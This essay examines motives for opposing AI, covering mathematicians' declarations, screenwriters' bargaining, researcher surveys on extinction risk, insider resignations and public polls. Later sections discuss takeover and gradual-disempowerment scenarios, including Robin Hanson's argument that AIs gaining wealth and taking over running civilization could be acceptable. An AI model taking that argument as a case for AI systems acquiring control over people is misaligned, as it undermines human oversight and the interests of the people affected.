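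The scenario does help separate status from income. If AI took over most of a senior lawyer's work while raising the value of their shares, the lawyer could end up richer but less important. If lawyers in that position strongly oppose AI, lost income can't be the reason. A junior lawyer with debts and no shares would lose both money and rank, so we could infer much less about motives from their opposition.

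### When rulers block new technology

Elites who fear a technology don't always try to stop it. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) modeled a ruler's choice between blocking innovation and allowing it. Innovation makes a country richer, and a ruler who stays in power can take a share. But it can also erode the advantages of incumbency, for example by enriching people outside the ruler's circle, making the ruler easier to replace. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the political replacement effect.

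In a much simplified version of the model, a ruler blocks an innovation if

p × V > q × (V + G).

V is the value of staying in power, G is what the ruler would gain from the innovation, p is the chance of staying in power if the ruler blocks it, and q is the chance if the ruler allows it. The table uses invented numbers, with V at 100 and G at 20.

| Ruler's position | Chance of survival if blocking | Chance of survival if allowing | Value of blocking | Value of allowing | Choice |
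|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenched | 99% | 97% | 99 | 116 | Allow |
| Fairly secure | 80% | 50% | 80 | 60 | Block |
| Highly contested | 30% | 28% | 30 | 34 | Allow |

An entrenched ruler can allow an innovation because hardly anything could dislodge them. A ruler surrounded by strong rivals has little advantage to lose, so blocking the innovation would give up its gains and protect almost nothing. Rulers are most likely to block an innovation when they have a firm hold on power that it would loosen.

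The model fits professions only in part. Mathematicians can't stop a company from training an AI model the way a ruler can refuse to let anyone build a railway. Lawyers and doctors come closer to having a veto, since licensing laws reserve some work for them. Professionals also don't collect taxes, so many of them would gain little from a technology that replaces them. If G is zero in the formula, all three rulers in the table should block the technology, whether they are secure or contested. Only professionals who expect to share in the gains, such as Milanović and Gilman's shareholding lawyers, face the trade-off in the model.

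Professionals with secure jobs may still have a lot of status to lose. Tenure, for example, protects a professor's job but not their reputation.

Elites may also prefer to redirect a technology rather than block it. Acemoglu (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, puts more weight on this possibility, using a framework in which a society's choice of technology affects how it can distribute resources. Professionals who feel threatened by AI might want a version that assists them, or rules about how companies use it, without wanting a pause.

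### What the mathematicians asked for

Mathematicians are a good test of the status explanation because AI has substituted for them so quickly. In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Etingof and Gerovitch of MIT's mathematics department write that AI can now produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help. The profession also has an unusually clear system for awarding status, in which credit goes to whoever proves a theorem first.

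In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) gives an example of how strong this incentive is. He recalls announcing what he considers his best theorem as a remark at the bottom of a slide, and he never wrote out the proof. He hoped somebody younger would do it, but because he had already claimed the result, nobody else could earn much credit by finishing the work.

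Mathematicians have responded to AI with two declarations. A working group of 16 academics published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) in June, after a conference the previous autumn and eight months of drafting. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people signed it.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics (Howlett, 2026). Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026).

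| Motive | What it predicts mathematicians would ask for | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Credit for humans only | Leiden: yes. Medallists: concern about attribution, but no rule |
| Income | Protected jobs, or payment for papers used in training | Leiden: consent for training, but no job guarantees. Medallists: neither |
| Principle | Proofs that people can check, understand and teach | Both, in detail |

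The best evidence for the status explanation is the Leiden group's rule that credit should go only to humans, not to automated systems. An accurate record would only require authors to disclose that a machine had found a proof. The group wants that disclosure but would still deny the machine credit. It argues that whoever gets credit must also answer for mistakes, and that a model's output rests on the work of many uncredited people. These are respectable reasons, but they also protect mathematicians' status.

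Income seems to matter less. The Leiden group warns that AI may disrupt hiring and funding, especially for people early in their careers, but most of its recommendations are about attribution, peer review and independence from companies. The medallists, few of whom can be worried about finding work themselves, call students one of their profession's most precious resources and ask for no money.

Both groups appeal to the principle that mathematics exists to produce human understanding, and that solving a problem is only a means to it. The objection already applies to a real proof. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the AI model Claude. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that the proof came as 17 million lines of computer-checked code that no human has read through. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we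 don't even know why the theorem is true."

Critics doubt that the medallists care only about understanding. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that AI upsets a system of prizes and prestige for solving hard problems first. He compares this to finding longitude at sea, a skill nobody mourns now that satellites do it. In the same article, the postdoctoral researcher Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results, but notes that universities have for decades rewarded mathematicians for the number of results they publish. The medallists could have proposed a different reward system but did not.

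Doğan's criticism of the declaration is fair, but it is less fair to some of the people behind it. McBurnett recounts that Terence Tao, the best-known signatory, had argued at that summer's international congress for putting less weight on being "first" to solve a problem and more on explaining and checking proofs. Etingof and Gerovitch go further. They want the profession to give up its "ownership culture" of priority and publication records, and to judge job candidates more by their talks, their teaching and how they discuss mathematics. A successful mathematician who was only defending a ranking would be unlikely to propose abolishing the system that produced it.

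Defenders of the status explanation can reply that if machines now win at proving theorems, mathematicians can protect their rank by deciding that judgment and exposition were what really mattered. But the explanation then covers both people who defend the old measure of merit and people who replace it, so nothing mathematicians propose could count against it. A better test will come if AI systems learn to explain proofs as well as the best teachers do, because someone who cares only about human understanding should then be satisfied.

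Status isn't the only possible reason for a mathematician to oppose AI. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, wrote in an endorsement of the Leiden Declaration that mathematics can thrive only in a community of human mathematicians. *End of Civilization News* reports that he develops his own ideas without AI and generally avoids reading AI-generated text. Giving up a tool that can settle a question in minutes is a sacrifice for a researcher, and a strange choice for someone trying to stay ahead of rivals who use it.

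Others care about who directs mathematics. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), Mark Braverman of Princeton objects that the question "What will happen to mathematics?" treats mathematicians as spectators. The Leiden group similarly fears that companies will steer research towards the problems that are easiest to automate. Both concerns are about power over a discipline, not over wages or whole economies.

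The interests of mathematicians can also coincide with those of science. Willison (2026) quotes Tao's warning that even a rumor of someone working on a problem can now set off a rush to solve it with AI, which gives researchers a reason to stop sharing promising ideas. Keeping an idea secret protects the researcher's credit but hurts everyone else. The medallists can therefore defend their status and mathematics at the same time, which makes it hard for others to tell which motivates them.

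### Mathematicians who did not sign

Mathematicians in similar positions disagree about AI more than we would expect if status determined their views. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers runs a group in Cambridge that was trying to get computers to prove theorems by studying how humans do it. Language models have now learned to prove theorems without those insights, which, as Gowers admits, removed one of the main motivations for the group's work. Yet he declined to join the other medallists in signing their letter (Gowers 2026, *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*).

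The disagreement is about what mathematics is for. Gowers thinks some mathematicians seek understanding to solve problems, others solve problems to gain understanding, and neither temperament is wrong. He felt the letter favored the second group. He also agrees that mathematics is in crisis, so he is hardly an enthusiast. Jacob Tsimerman, whom Coda Story lists among the 2026 Fields medallists, also did not sign the letter.

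Gowers discloses that OpenAI has given him free and early access to its models but has never paid him. He hopes that saying so will keep readers from dismissing his views because of who he is. He evidently expects some readers to suspect mathematicians who are relaxed about AI of selfish motives, as others suspect those who are alarmed.

Neither declaration opposes advanced AI in the strict sense. The Leiden group calls for "significantly increased public oversight" of the technology industry, citing warfare, surveillance and environmental damage, but lets mathematicians use AI if they disclose it. The medallists want companies to stop treating famous problems as a benchmark, but accept that AI could speed up genuine mathematical study. So even if status fully explained both documents, it would explain a dispute over how companies use AI in mathematics, not why anyone wants AI development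 to stop.

### What the screenwriters bargained for

American screenwriters had more leverage than mathematicians because they could go on strike. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, stopped work for nearly five months in 2023, and its demands included restrictions on AI. Under the agreement that ended the strike, AI-generated text does not count as literary or source material, so a studio can't use it to reduce a writer's credit. Studios can't require writers to use AI, and they must disclose when material they give writers was generated by AI. Writers may use AI if the studio consents.

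Human-only credit appears here too, but screenwriting credit also affects what writers are paid when their work is shown again. Rewriting a script generally pays less than writing one, so without the rule, a studio could generate a poor first draft with AI and hire a writer to "rewrite" it for a lower fee. The distributional explanation therefore predicts the demand for credit just as well as the status explanation does.

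The permission for writers to use AI is more informative. A union acting on the principle that only humans should write stories would have wanted a ban, and one that mainly wanted to preserve the mystique of writing probably would have too. The writers accepted a deal that allowed AI as long as it didn't reduce their pay or credit, which looks more like ordinary bargaining over a new machine. This shows what the union would settle for, and individual writers may well have wanted more.

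Creative workers outside the film industry often complain that AI companies trained their models on stolen work. Kumar and colleagues think that if creators deserve anything, it is a licensing fee, not a ban on training. Artists who would accept the fee have a distributional complaint, but those who would refuse any fee must care about something else, perhaps control over their own work, rank, or a belief that art should come from people.

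Kumar and colleagues also describe a thought experiment that could help identify the motive. It involves an image generator as good as today's, but built without using any artist's work. This system would compete with illustrators just as much, but no one could call it theft. A researcher could describe it to illustrators and ask whether they object to it less than to existing ones. If they object just as much, theft is not what drives their opposition. The researcher would still have to separate concern about lost commissions from concern about lost prestige, perhaps by telling half of the illustrators that their income is guaranteed.

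### Research on status threat

Political scientists have studied status threat mostly to explain votes for right-wing populists. The best-known American study is Diana Mutz's *Status threat, not economic hardship, explains the 2016 presidential vote* (2018), which used interviews with the same voters in 2012 and 2016. People whose finances had worsened were no more likely than others to move towards Donald Trump. Those who did had changed in other ways, such as in their views on trade and China, which Mutz interpreted as a sense that their group was losing its dominant position.

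The sociologist Stephen Morgan reanalyzed the same data in *Status Threat, Material Interests, and the 2016 Presidential Vote* (2018) and concluded that he could not use them to separate status from material interests. Someone who worries about trade with China may fear for America's standing or for a job at the local factory. The same problem arises in research on AI, because professionals whose status AI threatens usually risk losing income too.

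Thomas Kurer's *The Declining Middle* (2020) is more relevant because it deals with automation. Kurer followed workers in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom whose routine jobs were disappearing. Support for right-wing populists rose among workers who kept these jobs, not just among those who lost them. This suggests that technology can change people's politics by making them fear decline, even before they lose their jobs or wages.

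But the workers Kurer studied were mostly clerks and factory workers, and the study measured how they voted. None of these three studies covered AI, or attitudes to slowing any technology down. The four-country study of people who value work for its own sake is closer to the subject, but valuing one's work is not the same as wanting to outrank other people. So there is very little direct evidence that fear of losing status makes professionals want AI slowed.

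### Opposition outside the professions

Status could fully explain why elites oppose AI and still explain little of the public's opposition. Milanović and Gilman's doubly rich class is 3% of the population, while 64% of American adults say AI is developing too fast. Even if every member of that class said so purely to protect their rank, they would make up less than a twentieth of the adults who hold this view.

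The status explanation does little better if the threatened group is widened to everyone whose standing depends on education. Quinnipiac's March poll found hardly any difference in worry about AI between graduates and everyone else, and well-paid professionals in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment were slightly less inclined towards safety than others.

Elites could still shape other people's opinions of AI, as Kumar and colleagues suggest happens among professionals. If so, Americans who distrust professors and journalists should be fairly relaxed about AI. Republicans tend to distrust both, yet more than half say AI is developing too fast. Local residents also blocked or stalled 48 data-center projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to *AI Is the greatest grievance machine ever* (Wooldridge, 2026). People can object to a data center's appearance and its demand for water and electricity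 without being influenced by elites.

Wooldridge also gives a reason to think that status matters to people outside the elite. English weavers who smashed machines in the 1810s complained of losing their jobs, but also the value of their skills and control over their lives. A truck driver or a bookkeeper can be just as proud of doing something difficult. Broad opposition to AI is therefore evidence against the claim that the opposition comes from privileged people protecting their privileges, but not against the wider claim that many people dislike being made unnecessary.

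Many professionals also use the AI that supposedly threatens them. Collas (2026) reports that mathematicians use it to write, investigate hypotheses and produce examples. Tao appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months before signing the declaration. One mathematician told Coda Story that they were relieved when Claude solved a problem within 30 minutes, because it saved them from going down a dead end, but also disconcerted by how much it could do so quickly.

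Heavy use of AI is weaker evidence against the status explanation than it looks. A researcher whose rivals publish faster with AI has to use it or fall behind, even if both the researcher and the rivals would prefer that AI didn't exist. Similarly, cyclists who dope because everyone else does can sincerely want a ban. The status explanation has more trouble accounting for AI researchers, because some of them want to slow AI down even though more capable AI raises their standing.

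## Why do some people who build AI want to slow it down?

AI researchers gain money and prestige as AI improves. Yet in July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that AI may soon automate AI research, and that its abilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow this process. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* points out that they were asking for the option to slow down later, not for anyone to slow down yet.

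Fear of losing status or income could still motivate some of them, since automated AI research would replace AI researchers. But this explanation fits the best-known signatories poorly, because they are among the people with the most to gain from faster progress. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

### What AI researchers think

People who sign statements are a self-selected minority, so surveys are a better guide to the wider profession. The usual baseline is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. In answer to one question, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Kestin and Soares report a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean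 is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

Of the 675 researchers who answered a question about what rate of AI progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one.

Opinion may have shifted since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most capable systems. That would put researchers fairly close to the American public, 64% of whom say AI is developing too fast. But alarmed researchers may be more likely to answer such a survey. If 45% of all researchers wanted AI slowed or stopped, and they were one and a half times as likely to respond as other researchers, they would make up 55% of respondents.

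The same problem affects the larger survey in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which invited 99,516 authors of AI papers in June and July 2024. The paper reports a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the questionnaire. It analyzes 4,260 responses, from about 4% of those invited.

When asked what one thing most worried them about AI, only 3% of these researchers named existential risk. The most common single worry was malicious use, at 11%. In broader categories, at most 8% named extinction, loss of control or human disempowerment, while at most 15% named jobs, inequality or the concentration of power. These are upper limits because the team could put one answer in several categories.

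O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% figure as a corrective to a public debate that dwells on extinction. The figure shows that few researchers put extinction first, but it doesn't measure how many take it seriously. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, which is compatible with few of them ranking it first.

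O'Donovan and colleagues also object to asking researchers for such probabilities, because a number hides the researchers' uncertainty and implies that they have special knowledge of the future. This is a reasonable objection to treating 5% as a measurement of the danger. It matters less for explaining why some researchers want to slow AI down, because even a badly founded estimate can affect what a researcher wants done.

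More recent forecasts suggest why experts might want a slower pace. Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked a standing panel of AI experts about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and at 10% if by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

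Both forecasts run to 2100, so the lower one leaves 70 years for AI to become just as capable. The experts therefore seem to think powerful AI would be safer if it arrived later. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. But some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything that deadly could happen.

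### How experts differ from the public

Experts are not always less worried about AI than the public. Pew's 2025 comparison of the American public with 1,013 AI experts, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarize, found that the experts were more optimistic about AI but that both groups wanted more regulation.

The closest evidence on policy comes from *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), a May 2024 survey that put the same questions to 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. The questions were about AI systems that can feel and perceive the world from their own point of view, so the answers don't directly measure opposition to advanced AI. Some people might want to regulate such systems to protect the systems themselves.

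| Question | Experts | Public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks | 87% | 57% (UK) | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| Governments should regulate AI with subjective experience immediately | 41% | 66% (US) | Dreksler and colleagues |
| Developers should never build such AI | 17% | 41% (US) | Dreksler and colleagues |
| Developers should adopt safeguards against its risks now | 68% | 85% (US) | Dreksler and colleagues |
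| Median estimate of the chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in one event by 2050 | 62% | 35% | Forecasting Research |

Most of the researchers were open to regulation. Dreksler and colleagues found that 78% rejected the idea that governments should never regulate such systems, compared with 70% of the public. The researchers were divided on whether to regulate immediately, with 41% in favor and 40% against.

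Timelines don't seem to explain the difference, since the two groups' forecasts did not differ significantly and the median respondent in each expected a 50% chance of such systems by 2050. Perceived danger could explain part of it, since 59% of the public and 46% of researchers thought these systems would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI. But even if holding that belief always turned an opponent of immediate regulation into a supporter, the 13-point difference in belief could account for only about half of the 25-point gap. Researchers may also worry about how regulation would affect their own work, or know better how hard it would be to write workable rules.

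Experts give a serious AI accident or attack a much higher probability than the public does (last row of the table), so they are not less afraid in every respect. Many of them apparently expect AI both to be very useful and to cause at least one disaster.

### Why experts can be both hopeful and alarmed

A researcher who thinks AI will be very powerful has reason to expect both greater benefits and greater harms from it. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey by Luye Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of 8%. About 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. The scientists were also more likely to be plainly positive (21% against 4%).

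Expecting artificial general intelligence can likewise lead one researcher to speed up and another to campaign for a pause. In O'Donovan and colleagues' own survey, 51% of researchers agreed that it was inevitable. Of these researchers, 5% named extinction or alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. But they were also much more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible.

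An optimistic majority can also coexist with a very alarmed minority because the profession attracts both. Most people who think AI will do little good choose another career, but some enter the field because they think AI is dangerous. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that "we all die" because of AI smarter than humans at about 50% (Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*), which is ten times the median in the 2023 survey.

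### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" AI could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. The post had over 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026).

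Coxon complained that the companies' safety work couldn't withstand the pressure to compete, not that it was fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Researchers see the hazards but carry on because they believe a rival would move faster if they stopped. Coxon also objected to private companies making such a decision alone. This objection is about power and would remain even if the technology turned out to be safe.

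Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. According to GDN Online, he considered the risk from existing models low and worried about AI that might soon improve itself.

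The reaction to Hubinger's estimate was more unusual than the estimate itself. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that modern AI depends on, has put the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, said that employees were generally more concerned the more senior they were (VandeHei and Allen, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). If Marks is right, self-interest is unlikely to explain their concern, because senior employees usually own more of the company. But this is one person's impression of his colleagues, and no survey has tested it.

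Coxon and Hubinger agree that the danger is real, yet one left and the other stayed. Both choices can be reasonable. Suppose, for illustration, that an Anthropic researcher thinks the risk of extinction is 10% if every company races, 11% if the most careful company drops out, and 4% if they all slow down together. That researcher should stay and campaign for an agreement, as the July signatories did. Another researcher might think that Anthropic's participation speeds up the race, so the risk would fall to 9% without it. That researcher has a good reason to leave. The two fear extinction equally but disagree about whether a careful company makes the race safer.

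Staying at an AI company is therefore poor evidence that someone doesn't believe the warnings. Employees may also find it convenient to believe that their company makes the world safer, since that belief lets them keep a large salary without feeling guilty.

### What Coxon gave up

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees must stay for six before they own any of the shares the company promises them. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon therefore left with no equity. The company was weeks away from selling shares to the public, at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. Someone who mainly wanted money would have waited two more months before resigning.

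The sacrifice makes profit an unlikely motive, though still a possible one because Coxon owns equity in OpenAI. But he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, which seems unlikely to raise the value of his shares. He also said he was leaving the industry, so he presumably gave up future pay worth more than a few months of equity.

Resigning can raise a person's standing. Coxon was a little-known engineer who became famous within a day, and people who worry about AI risk are likely to admire someone who gives up money for the cause. Counting only the equity he lost therefore overstates his sacrifice, but nobody else can measure how much his new standing is worth to him.

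Coxon's later comments are some further evidence that his resignation expressed what he believes. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he was worried about what pressure would do in the future. He also called the word "doom" "kind of silly". Somebody who only wanted attention would have been tempted to claim that the company had already done something terrible.

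Signing the July statement required much less sacrifice. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed it, so their employees had little reason to fear for their jobs. Some may have signed because their managers and colleagues had. The number of signatures is good evidence that concern had become respectable inside the companies, but weak evidence of how much any one person would give up to act on it.

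Hubinger's reply falls somewhere between the two. Some people read it as marketing, but The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reports that it could complicate the sale of Anthropic's shares. Warning future shareholders that the product might kill them could lower the share price instead of raising it.

People have given up far more than equity for false beliefs, so even a great sacrifice is evidence only of sincerity. Coxon's resignation makes it more likely that fear of catastrophe really does drive some insiders, but it is weak evidence of how likely the catastrophe is.

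### The AI safety community

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues trace AI safety largely to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. They describe a community whose members meet on internet forums, get career advice, publish forecasts and safety research, and enter prize competitions. Members also take jobs in AI companies, universities and policy organizations, where they spread the community's ideas.

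In such a community, people can gain friends, jobs and respect by taking extinction seriously. A safety researcher may therefore gain status by warning about AI, unlike the professors and artists whom Kumar and colleagues criticize, who already have status to defend. The community could also help explain why many alarmed people work at the same few companies, since it encouraged some of them to go there.

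But social ties don't show that the beliefs are wrong, and skeptics have communities too. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI, a view their employers presumably welcome.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with safety research are also the least concerned about catastrophe. Experts may become more worried when they learn the arguments, or it may be that only people who are already worried bother to read them. Most newcomers in Kestin and Soares' Harvard audience raised their estimates after a talk, which fits the first explanation, but they had chosen to attend. A fairer test would be to assign AI researchers at random to read either the safety literature or its best critics, and ask them months later whether they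 wanted AI slowed.

The sociology of science also gives a reason to doubt very confident claims in either direction. Donald MacKenzie found that the people who work most closely on a technology are often less certain about it than people one step removed, who rely on it without seeing its problems. Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction is compatible with this, since it leaves up to a 90% chance of survival. Inside an AI company, Axios writes, such a figure can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty". People outside hear it more like an airline's announcement that one flight in ten will crash.

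### Researchers who are not alarmed

Many skeptical researchers think the people using AI are more dangerous than AI itself. One respondent told O'Donovan and colleagues that they feared people deploying much "more 'stupid' AI" for their own benefit, not a rogue superintelligence. Others said that current AI was only a collection of statistical methods and that the public had fallen for hype. Hype was the main worry of 10% of those who doubted that artificial general intelligence was inevitable, compared with 2% of those who expected it.

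Some also doubt that present methods can lead to general intelligence. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it. This doubt was a common reason for dismissing warnings about extinction, but it is now less convincing. McBurnett recounts that in November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A skeptic can still argue that being good at mathematics is very different from wanting, or being able, to seize control.

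People have given similar warnings before. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. That forecast was wrong, so it is fair to trust the next one a little less. But getting the timing wrong is weaker evidence against the danger itself, particularly as AI companies now say they are close to automating AI research.

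People who doubt that AI will cause extinction may still object to how companies develop it. In the survey of association members, 77% would prioritize an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing general intelligence directly. O'Donovan and colleagues found that most researchers thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities, and two-thirds wanted the people who create AI systems held responsible for the systems' effects.

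Some signatories of the July statement have similar concerns. One of them, Laura Weidinger, objected to a "mindless race" without assurances about governance, safety or whether the technology would serve the public interest, so proof that AI was safe would address only one of her concerns.

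## Would people still object if AI were safe and its gains shared?

Most Americans don't seem to welcome a future in which AI companies have learned to make superintelligence safe and governments share out the wealth so that nobody is poor. This suggests that opposition to AI has causes other than fear of extinction or of an unfair division of the gains. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success, and *Building an unpopular world* (2026), by Ruxandra Teslo, gives the results.

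| Answer | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View a future run by AI negatively | 67% |
| Reject a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

Only 20% welcomed a world without work, and 15% were unsure.

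Many of the 58% who would push the button would probably have chosen to slow AI development instead, had the question offered that option. When Quinnipiac University offered both a slowdown and a stop, more people chose the slowdown, and CBS News did not find a majority for stopping AI in September. At least 13% would push the button without wanting a world that never has superintelligent agents, and they may have imagined a reversible halt.

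The answers about work and government are also weaker evidence than they appear, because people asked to assume that AI is safe and its gains shared may not believe it. Most people take a world without work to mean a world without wages, and they may reject it because they don't believe anyone would pay them to do nothing. Similarly, a "world run by superintelligent AI" may remind them of the disaster they were asked to set aside.

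*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which 64% of 1,505 American adults agreed that AI will undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks. The other 36% chose the statement that AI will help people find greater purpose by freeing them from routine tasks. A generous basic income would not obviously reassure the 64%.

### Losing leverage

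Teslo thinks people sense that these futures would take away their control over their lives, even if they can't name the worry. They have leverage now because employers need their labor and institutions need their participation. Her essay opens with an interview in which Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, predicts that nearly everyone will become permanently unemployable and dependent on welfare. Lin adds that "people should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI". Teslo isn't sure this future will arrive. But she argues that if AI's developers are right about both the danger and the reward, they are asking people to accept a 10% chance of extinction for a world most of them don't want.

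The theory behind this reading comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because neither could function without human labor and cooperation. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always held.

About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies mostly make things that people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did nearly all the work, wages would shrink towards nothing, and companies would have almost no reason to cater to people who relied on them.

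Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Carvalho used a similar need to explain why owners of capital accepted public schooling and welfare. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government's need for people limits what a ruler can do, since soldiers can refuse orders and officials can delay carrying them out. "Rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A state that taxed AI companies instead of workers, and used AI for its police and army, would have even less reason to listen.

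People as a whole could lose their influence without anyone planning it or any AI system rebelling. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions would lose business to a faster rival that doesn't, and countries would face the same pressure from each other. This could happen even if each system did exactly what its operators asked, so making individual systems safe would not be enough to prevent it.

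Sharing the gains might not be enough either. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens living on government payments would depend entirely on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Redistribution would move the problem from the economy to the state. In the worst case, AI systems could outbid people for land and energy until people could no longer afford to live.

Some cases fit this theory poorly. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil revenue, although it was one before it found the oil and still taxes its citizens heavily. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers, taxpayers and soldiers who expect to retire one day and would object if the state abandoned the old. In a world without work, nobody would have that protection. We don't know how well votes alone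 would protect people, because no country has relied only on them.

The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stalled at a level where companies and armies still needed many people, those people would keep some of their leverage.

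Even if the theory is right, it may not be why people dislike these futures, since few of Blue Rose's respondents were probably thinking about rentier states. There is better evidence that people worry about control in some form. In December 2025, an AI interviewer held open-ended conversations with tens of thousands of people in 159 countries for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. According to DIGIT, 22.3% raised concerns about jobs and the economy, and almost as many, 21.9%, raised concerns about autonomy and agency. The participants all used Anthropic's product, so they don't represent the public.

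### Hostility to an unfamiliar mind

The economist Robin Hanson, who opposes a pause, argued in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023) that people object to AIs because they "other" them, or treat them as an outside group to suspect, exclude or dominate. He attributes some of this to prejudice against "a metal mind" and some to fear of change, heightened by how little people know about future AI.

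Hanson thinks the practical problems are manageable. People could buy insurance that pays out if AI suddenly takes most jobs, backed by the companies, land and hardware that would then become valuable. Finding meaning without work would be "a nice problem to have", since rich elites have often managed it through sport, art or study. He accepts that AIs might gradually acquire more wealth than humans and take over running civilization, but he does not think this would be unacceptable if they earned their position under the rules people already use to decide which humans are in charge.

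In *this time is always different*, a 2026 post, Hanson compares AIs to descendants. Every generation is replaced by a younger one that disagrees with it and whose views eventually prevail, and people mostly accept this. Because developers train AIs on human writing, Hanson thinks AIs will inherit much of human culture and deserve the same acceptance.

The 72% who oppose legal rights for AI, the largest majority in the Blue Rose results, fit this explanation well. Rainie and Anderson found that 65% of American adults had used a chatbot in the past week, and that 43% of users consult chatbots on major decisions. Such widespread use is consistent with the explanation, because prejudiced people have often been content to employ the groups they despised, as long as those groups stayed subordinate. A person can similarly be happy to take advice from an AI and still recoil from the idea of one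 with rights.

Rejection of a world without work is harder to explain as prejudice against AI minds. The laborers of 1830 broke threshing machines, which had no minds. Hanson could attribute this to fear of change, but that is a different motive, which people could also feel about a new motorway.

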